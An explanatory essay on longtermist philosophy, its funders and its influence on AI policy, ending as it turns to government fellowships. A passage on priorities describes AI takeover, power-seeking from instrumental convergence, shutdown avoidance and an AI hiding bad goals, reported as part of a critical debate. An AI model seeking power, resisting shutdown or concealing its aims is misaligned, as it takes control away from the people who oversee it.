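# Longtermism as a movement and its influence on AI policy

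## What longtermists claim, and the main objections

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Philosophers, many of them at Oxford, developed it over about four decades, and since about 2017 it has also been a movement with its own funders, institutes and careers. The movement developed within effective altruism (EA), a wider movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Many effective altruists are not longtermists and would rather fund work such as distributing malaria nets. Longtermists' beliefs have led them to put much of their effort into artificial intelligence (AI), and both supporters and critics credit them with influencing executive orders, laws and elections.

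Most people who call for a long view have decades in mind, or at most a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe a much longer horizon, in which what people should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. Their Oxford volume, *Essays on Longtermism*, has both supporters and critics among its contributors.

### The argument and its history

The case for longtermism has three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormously many of them, and people alive today can affect how those lives go or whether anyone gets to live them. Few philosophers deny that a child who suffers in 300 years suffers as badly as a child today. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises and what follows if all three are true.

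In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, mainly because of the future lives it would prevent, rather than the extra 1% of deaths. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, even if it took them centuries.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds roughly ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each could sustain ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

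Bostrom concluded that ensuring space settlement eventually happens matters far more than speeding up the technology for it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

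Beckstead (2013) defended the view systematically in a Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Its main claim is that what matters most, in expectation, is to do what is best for "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions, billions and trillions of years. "In expectation" means averaging over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Trajectory includes more than survival, because a civilisation that survives with bad values or bad institutions could also lose most of the future's potential value.

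Beckstead belonged to a small circle. Parfit, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord all commented on his work, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, read every chapter. Beckstead was by then a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*). Two books later took the argument to general readers. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) made the case through existential risks, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defended longtermism more broadly and explored its practical implications.

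### Strong longtermism

On the plain version of the view, the long-run future is one key priority, and there can be others. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend something much bolder: that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They state it precisely, as two claims about the weightiest decisions that people now face:

1. any option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future, and
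2. any such option does far more good after the far future begins than before it.

Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as starting a surprisingly long time after a decision, say, 100 years. They judge options by the information available at the time of the decision, because nobody can know how things will turn out.

This is a thesis about what is good. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" separately argues that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies. According to the paper, this does not permit atrocities for the sake of the future, partly because there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve a similar good.

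"The Case for Strong Longtermism" considers how a society or a person should spend money that can go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. It says that strong longtermism might also hold for government policy within a narrower field, but that this is far from obvious. So accepting the paper's whole argument about philanthropy does not by itself give someone a reason to support or oppose any particular AI bill.

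Longtermists also have to explain how anything done now could still matter in a million years. Most effects fade, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that in many decisions the far-off effects are negligible. They look instead for persistent states, conditions the world is likely to stay in for a very long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest case. If the world might soon settle into either a good persistent state or a bad one, making the good one more likely has a benefit that does not fade.

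### The AI example in numbers

Greaves and MacAskill compare ways to spend $100. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life on average. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, well below the 1% to 10% they find in expert judgment. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk.

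Reducing a 0.1% risk by 1% lowers it by 1 in 100,000. If that takes a billion dollars, or ten million lots of $100, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, that equals a trillion expected lives saved per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill regard 10²⁴ as a minimum for the expected number of future lives. If humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species and stays on Earth, with ten billion lives a century, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come. A settled solar system gives 10²⁷ lives, a settled Milky Way 10³⁶, and a Milky Way full of digital minds 10⁴⁵. The expected number is an average of such figures weighted by their probability, so the largest can dominate even when they are unlikely. Giving a 0.01% chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the total. For a reader who gives no credence to space settlement or digital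 minds, 10²⁴ is ten billion times too high.

The table shows the results for different inputs. Greaves and MacAskill give most of them. The other two, for 10¹⁸ lives with sceptical odds and for only people now alive, come from the same multiplication.

| Lives at stake | Chance of AI catastrophe | Share averted by $1 billion | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.1% | 1% | 1 trillion |
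| 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1% | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.008 |
| *Bednets, for comparison* | | | *0.025* |

The result depends heavily on how many future lives are assumed. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, AI safety spending would still match bednets even if its odds of success were forty trillion times worse than assumed. With 10¹⁴ lives, the probabilities start to matter, and sufficiently sceptical estimates put bednets ahead by a factor of 25. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of a smaller future and sceptical probabilities unreasonable, though they grant that the issue is contentious and that they have no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety spending achieves.

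If only people now alive count, AI safety saves a life for about $12,500, roughly three times the cost of saving one with bednets. The cost falls to about $250 if the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the catastrophe would kill everyone. That 5% is the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite. Someone who accepts that estimate can favour AI safety without any longtermist premise.

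Greaves and MacAskill also assume that future welfare should not be discounted merely for being in the future, and they concede that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are less united, with 38% of specialists on the question endorsing a zero rate in one survey.

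### Can anyone foresee effects that far off?

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the worry that we have no idea what our actions will do in the long run. In its simplest form, it concerns trivial choices such as a trip to the shops, which changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, and eventually everything else. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such effects cancel out, because we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. They argue that money for AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think the money is as likely to backfire as to work.

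Greaves and MacAskill also discuss a harder case: a longtermist in the Middle Ages might well have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering that science might matter more. Today's longtermists may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a choice can be rational given the available evidence, and that people can always reserve some probability for possibilities they haven't thought of. This seems right as a defence of the medieval longtermist's rationality, but it doesn't make the results any better, and a legislator who takes advice from longtermists presumably cares about results.

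Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quantified the worry by comparing $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives. Tarsney assumes that the spending on existential risk raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low guess based on the small share of the world's labour that $1 million can buy.

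The comparison then depends on how long the benefit lasts. Each year, an outside event could wipe it out, such as human extinction from another cause. In a model where civilisation spreads to the stars, the existential-risk option wins if the yearly chance of such an event is below about 0.0135%, or roughly 1.3% a century. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity even odds of surviving the next hundred years. If that level of danger were permanent, the yearly chance would be about fifty times the threshold.

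Tarsney concludes that expected value still tends to favour the longtermist option, because nobody can rule out a very safe and very large future. On some plausible views of the world, though, nearly all of that advantage comes from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

### Cumulative risk and the "time of perils"

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and an editor of the Oxford volume, has pressed a related objection since 2022. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. A civilisation that gets through this century can then look forward to a future worth *v*/*r*. Now suppose that some project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so the project is worth

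(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

In this model, raising the risk does not make reducing it more valuable, because a higher risk also shortens the future that the reduction would protect. Even a project that removed all of this century's danger would be worth only *v*, the value of a single century of human life, because the dangers of later centuries would remain. This is awkward for longtermists, who often base their case on how dangerous the present is.

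The effect on the AI example is large. With a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to last about five more centuries, which amounts to some 5 × 10¹⁰ lives on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill's other inputs then give 0.05 lives per $100, which is twice as good as bednets but not astronomically better.

Longtermists mostly reply that the risk will not stay constant. They say we live in a "time of perils" because our technology has advanced faster than our wisdom, and that if we survive it, the danger will fall and stay low. Perhaps people will settle several planets, so no single disaster can reach everyone, or perhaps well-designed AI will guard against the other threats. If this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.001%, then cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, to 19.8%, is worth 200 centuries of human life. If the risk were 20% in every later century too,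 the same cut would be worth only a hundredth of a century.

So the reply works if the premise is true. But the fall has to be very steep, come soon and last for an extremely long time, and Thorstad thinks longtermists have given little reason to expect all that. The track record of forecasters cannot settle the matter, since as far as Tarsney knows, there is no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

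Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question a different assumption in their Oxford volume chapter, which they outline in an online *Summary thread*. They argue that extinction deserves priority over smaller disasters only if the population would partly recover from the smaller ones. If a disaster kills 10% of people and numbers never recover, it also reduces the number of future lives by 10%, and preventing it does as much long-run good per life endangered as preventing extinction. They checked three standard models of fertility. Only the Malthusian model clearly predicts a recovery after a disaster that kills people but spares buildings and machines, and none predicts one after a disaster that destroys everything in equal proportion. Parfit's comparison of the two wars relies on the population recovering.

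### Tiny probabilities

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. Many people who otherwise accept expected-value reasoning reject it in this case. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles "fanaticism", and Greaves and MacAskill consider it one of the most likely places for their argument to fail.

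Their defence is that the alternatives are also bad. Suppose there is a long series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a far bigger prize. Anyone who would take the first gamble but refuse the last must at some point turn down a vastly bigger prize because of a minute drop in probability. Beckstead had already reached this problem in 2013 and offered no solution, advising only that we keep using our inconsistent principles "tastefully".

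Greaves and MacAskill's second, more practical reply is that the probabilities may not be that tiny. By their estimate, $1 billion has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to guard against a smaller risk, about one in a million. This reply works for governments and very large funders, but a donor with $10,000 buys a one-in-ten-billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the worry may stand at this scale.

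### People who might never exist

The argument so far treats the absence of future people as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would be terrible for those it killed, but the lives that never began would not be a loss to anyone. Bostrom noted in 2003 that if no one alive today will live to share in a cosmic future, each living person would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but on the same broad scale as world poverty or disease.

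Beckstead argued that person-affecting views run into severe difficulties of their own. Greaves and MacAskill avoid that dispute by arguing that in many AI scenarios humanity, or something that succeeds it, does not die out. A vast population exists either way, so the question is whether those lives go well. Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, considers the common intuition that we have no moral reason to create happy people but strong reason not to create miserable ones. The long-run future can still matter overwhelmingly on that view, given some further assumptions, because it could contain a great many lives not worth living.

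Almost anything that changes the course of history also changes who gets born, so a good future and a bad one would contain different people. On the strictest person-affecting views, such outcomes cannot be compared. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes those views implausible. They point out that climate policy also changes who will exist, yet hardly anyone thinks it pointless for that reason. A reader who accepts this comparison has little reason to dismiss the longtermist argument about AI on the same grounds.

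The debate has since moved towards how much longtermism would demand. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, another chapter of the Oxford volume, by Greaves and Tarsney, describes a gap between the minimal view that the standard arguments support and a more expansive one, and reaches no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. The 2021 paper had also left open whether strong longtermism would remain true in a world that already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

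### From the long-run future to AI

Longtermists arrived at AI, which is not part of the three premises, by asking which persistent states the world might soon enter and what it would cost to change the odds. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for three kinds of spending show the resulting ranking.

| Lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
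| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI ranks first in every column, and in the last one it is the only entry that exceeds the 0.025 lives for bednets. It also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but the AI row rests on expert opinion and the authors' own judgment of what a billion dollars would do.

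They had other reasons for making AI a high priority. AI could do lasting damage without causing extinction, so the argument holds under most person-affecting views. One danger they describe is takeover, in which a system far more capable than people seizes control to pursue its own aims. Another is entrenchment, in which a dictator uses advanced AI to rule the world and then hands power to a machine that keeps the regime going indefinitely. The field was also small. By their account, Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) was the only major foundation that made AI risk a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it.

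*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) tries to weaken the case for the takeover scenario. The usual argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. It concludes that a capable AI system would tend to seek power and might disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that a system would not necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but very few of them rob banks, because they care about other things too. To support the prediction of catastrophe, Thorstad argues, proponents must show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power.

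Some researchers have tried to prove something close to this. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that if one shuffles the rewards an idealised agent attaches to different outcomes, at least as many of the shuffles favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Shutdown closes off every option, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies that we can learn little about a trained agent by counting shuffles. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but it does not follow that a decently raised person was ever likely to become a mugger.

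Thorstad's evidence about real systems is weaker. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but not how much weight a more capable system would give that answer when acting on its own. Thorstad also notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

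Thorstad concludes that if the leading arguments for AI risk are weak, the case for longtermism is weaker too, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more important. How much more important depends on the earlier disputes. The argument doesn't affect the entrenchment scenario, in which a human has the ambition. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, doubts about AI would have to cut the estimated value of AI safety work about five thousandfold before work on pandemics ranked higher. Someone who expects 10²⁴ future lives could accept most of what Thorstad says and still rank AI first. For someone who expects 10¹⁴, a thousandfold cut would leave AI safety only four times as good as bednets, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

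## How the movement organised and who pays for it

Longtermists had a research institute before the effective altruism movement had a name. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, and Ord and Beckstead later worked there. In California, a small group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already studying the dangers of advanced AI.

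Effective altruism began with Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, which at first mostly meant charities for the global poor rather than longtermist causes. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed as a legal home for both organisations, and it now runs conferences and supports local groups.

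80,000 Hours has shifted its focus substantially towards AI, and announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on the subject. According to its *Grantmaking for AI safety*, most organisations on its job board rely largely on grants, as does 80,000 Hours itself.

Three other groups matter for AI policy. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million the next year. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, began as part of FHI and became independent in 2021. Its researchers study how governments and companies could control advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety, which the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded in San Francisco in 2022, does technical research and public advocacy.

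FHI closed in April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. By then many former FHI researchers were working at GovAI, grantmakers or AI companies.

### Going public in 2023

Until 2023 these groups mostly did research, trained people and advised officials in private. Then ChatGPT gave them a public audience. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. No major lab paused, although more than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Musk, who had incorporated a new AI company that month.

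The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in its one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so chief executives could sign it without accepting any limits on their companies.

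Some critics attributed the pause letter to longtermism. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied within days that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing. Gebru had made a similar complaint in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, calling it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. The critics had a point about FLI, whose founders had worried about extinction for years. But the letter also warned about propaganda and job losses, and most of its signatories had no recorded tie to longtermism.

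### Moskovitz, Tuna and the other donors

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna, have given more to this work than anyone else. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The largest share of their giving has gone to global health causes, such as malaria prevention and clean water, rather than to AI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

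They made their first AI grants in 2015. Tuna recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for years she was glad her colleagues worked on AI safety but did not share their urgency. She changed her mind as AI progressed and because she trusted the staff closest to it. On AI safety, the staff seem to have led the donor.

By mid-2022 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had directed about $260 million in total to AI risks, according to MIT Technology Review. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety, security and building up the field, so they may leave out some policy grants. Its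 policy grantees have included the think tanks CSET and RAND and the Horizon fellowship programme.

Other funders are much smaller, though several are growing quickly. The table uses estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
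| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |

The bulletin's $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the grantmaker's own because it includes all public grants from two funds, one of which covers more than AI. On these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly three quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Both shares are approximate because some grants pass through two funders and appear twice.

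Tallinn has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification for data centres and off-switches among his policy priorities. This list makes it easier to compare what he wants with a law's provisions, although a grantee may want the same things for other reasons.

FLI received its biggest gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, donated Shiba Inu cryptocurrency that FLI valued at about $665 million. That was more than twice what Open Philanthropy had directed to AI risks by mid-2022. With this money, FLI could campaign for years without needing approval from Open Philanthropy or anyone else.

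### FTX

For most of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried looked like a rival to Moskovitz and Tuna as the movement's main donor. Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving away nearly all the proceeds, and in February he launched the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects. Beckstead ran the fund and MacAskill advised it. By June it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, and Bankman-Fried was talking of giving away up to $1 billion by the end of the year.

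FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund had resigned the day before, warning that the fund might be unable to honour many of its grants. The bankruptcy estate then tried to recover money already paid out. It questioned the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million the center had received, and the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours agreed to return about $27 million. In 2024 a court sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud.

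FTX's collapse left the movement's AI work more dependent on Open Philanthropy. It also hurt the reputation of people who had never taken its money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs an animal welfare charity, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The table suggests that they have barely begun to diversify their funding in AI safety.

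### The money arriving in 2026

Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for its sudden growth. Its staff think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors and want organisations to be ready to use the money well.

Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 the funder also launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to found new AI safety organisations. Much of the money in both cases is for work that no established group was doing.

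The expected wave depends on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, values employees' options and other equity at close to $250 billion at the offer price. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the company will own the fund outright and has said its equity will not pay for lobbying or political giving.

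Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but even a small share would transform the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on AI safety in total by mid-2026. If the founders gave the field 5% of what they have pledged, that would be $5.6 billion.

Very little of this money can have influenced policy yet. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some sold earlier, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. But the listing came too late to explain any law or executive order before the end of November 2026.

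### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The movement had links to AI companies long before the listing. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and, with another board member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

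In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly as a chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks.

The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

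It is hard to tell whether the grant changed much. In a forum discussion called *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had talked it over with Karnofsky was virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the money, and thought it would most likely have raised its next round sooner. Another asked whether OpenAI would still have achieved enough to win Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019.

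Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Two other directors with links to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the four who voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley then left the board. That week the movement lost most of whatever influence it still had at OpenAI.

By then a second company, Anthropic, had closer ties. The Amodeis and several colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic also invested. So four of the six funders in the table above trace back to Anthropic's first investors. FTX invested $500 million in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate later sold that stake to repay creditors.

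Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. Anthropic was valued at $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 0.8% stake would be worth about $10 billion.

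In 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic's rising value funds METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the company's models, through Moskovitz's philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the couple get no personal benefit from the transferred shares, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. METR says it has never taken payment for assessing a named company.

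These replies address personal profit but not the wider problem. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. A nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, even if nobody gets richer. This gives its advisers a reason to go easy on the company. Bass's claim, as Protos reports it, does not show whether any of them has done so.

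In response to this worry, Coefficient Giving has had a policy since October 2026 of donating any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the policy is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". Berger, its CEO, flatly rejected the impression that the organisation is the "Anthropic Foundation" when Smith interviewed him for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

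Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, are now married, so the family link is also closer than it was in 2017. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy. While still at Open Philanthropy, he disclosed that the marriage gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who effective altruists are

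Most of the data on the movement's members concern effective altruists in general. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that 68.8% of respondents to a 2024 survey were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, and that their average age was 32.4. The shares of men and white respondents had hardly changed since a 2020 survey, which found 71% and 76%. People chose whether to answer, and the figures are weak evidence of who works in AI policy groups.

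Effective altruists are also common at Anthropic, though its leaders keep some distance from the movement. Dario Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and another founder, Ben Mann, wrote a post in 2019 about identifying as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. These details come from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, whose publisher gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Daniela Amodei said in a 2025 interview that she did not identify with the term.

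### Why groups dropped the longtermist label

Several organisations have stopped calling themselves or their programmes longtermist. Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", and Longview's Longtermism Fund, which launched in 2022, became the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Reputation is part of the reason groups avoid the labels "effective altruist" and "longtermist", which became awkward after FTX collapsed. Berger told Smith that the effective altruism label "definitely has a lot of baggage", but added that Coefficient Giving still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. Tuna prefers to stress the ideas. By September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name, which gave groups that work in Washington another reason to avoid the label.

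The other explanation is that many of these groups no longer need the philosophy. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a high enough risk justifies safety spending for the sake of people now alive. Groups that expect the danger within a few years have even less need to appeal to the far future. I would guess that both explanations are true of most groups, and outsiders cannot easily tell one from the other.

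### How to judge influence

This makes a group's own description an unreliable guide. A group may have dropped the word and kept the belief, or it may never have held the belief at all. It helps to sort the people and organisations in each policy dispute by what the record shows:

- **Self-described longtermists** have said that they hold the view. MacAskill and Ord are examples.
- **Grantees of longtermist funders** have taken money from a donor or programme with longtermist roots, whatever they believe themselves. GovAI and the Center for AI Safety belong here. Coefficient Giving counts as such a funder for its AI work, but not for its malaria grants.
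- **Others who share the concern about AI** have neither tie. Hinton, who came to it after decades of building neural networks, is the best-known example.

Some people's ties to the movement are hard to interpret. Bengio's institute in Montreal received an Open Philanthropy grant for safety research in 2017. He began warning the public about extinction in 2023, and in 2025 he started a nonprofit lab, LawZero, with money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and FLI. The grants are equally consistent with funders buying a famous advocate and with funders backing a scientist who had reached his own conclusions.

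A list of grants reveals little about whether funders set the agenda or chose grantees who already shared their ideas. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders select for ideas they already like, perhaps without meaning to. If so, grantees may have received funding because they already agreed with their donors. In other cases, the funder does set the agenda. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), a forum post by Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser, lists work that the funder wanted but could not find anyone to do, including policy advocacy in neglected countries.

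The records also have gaps. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees by default, partly to protect their privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Coefficient Giving also does not list some of its grants. The absence of a tie from the records is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

A law may contain what an advocate asked for even if the advocate had no influence on it. Officials may have wanted it already, or a company or another lobby may have asked for it too. The case for influence is stronger if the advocate proposed it before officials had a draft, if the final text has an unusual number or phrase from that proposal, or if the people who wrote the law say where they got it. The case is weaker if governments that the advocates never reached adopted similar rules. Failed requests also matter, because a list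 of successes alone would make almost any lobby look powerful.

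## Fellowships, think tanks and the 2022 chip export controls

By 2019 longtermist funders were paying for policy expertise in Washington through channels that scientific societies, universities and companies had used for decades. These channels exist partly because the government is short of experts. House offices, for instance, had 3,040 fewer staff in 2015 than in 1979, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO is a watchdog that criticises how Congress handles outside fellows and also sponsors some itself.

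### How outside money pays for government staff

In the executive branch, the main channel is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities, some nonprofits and other eligible bodies lend employees to federal agencies. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. According to the Office of Personnel Management's guide *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency may pay all, some or none of the salary. Borrowed staff must follow federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars them from working on matters in which they or their home organisation have a financial interest.

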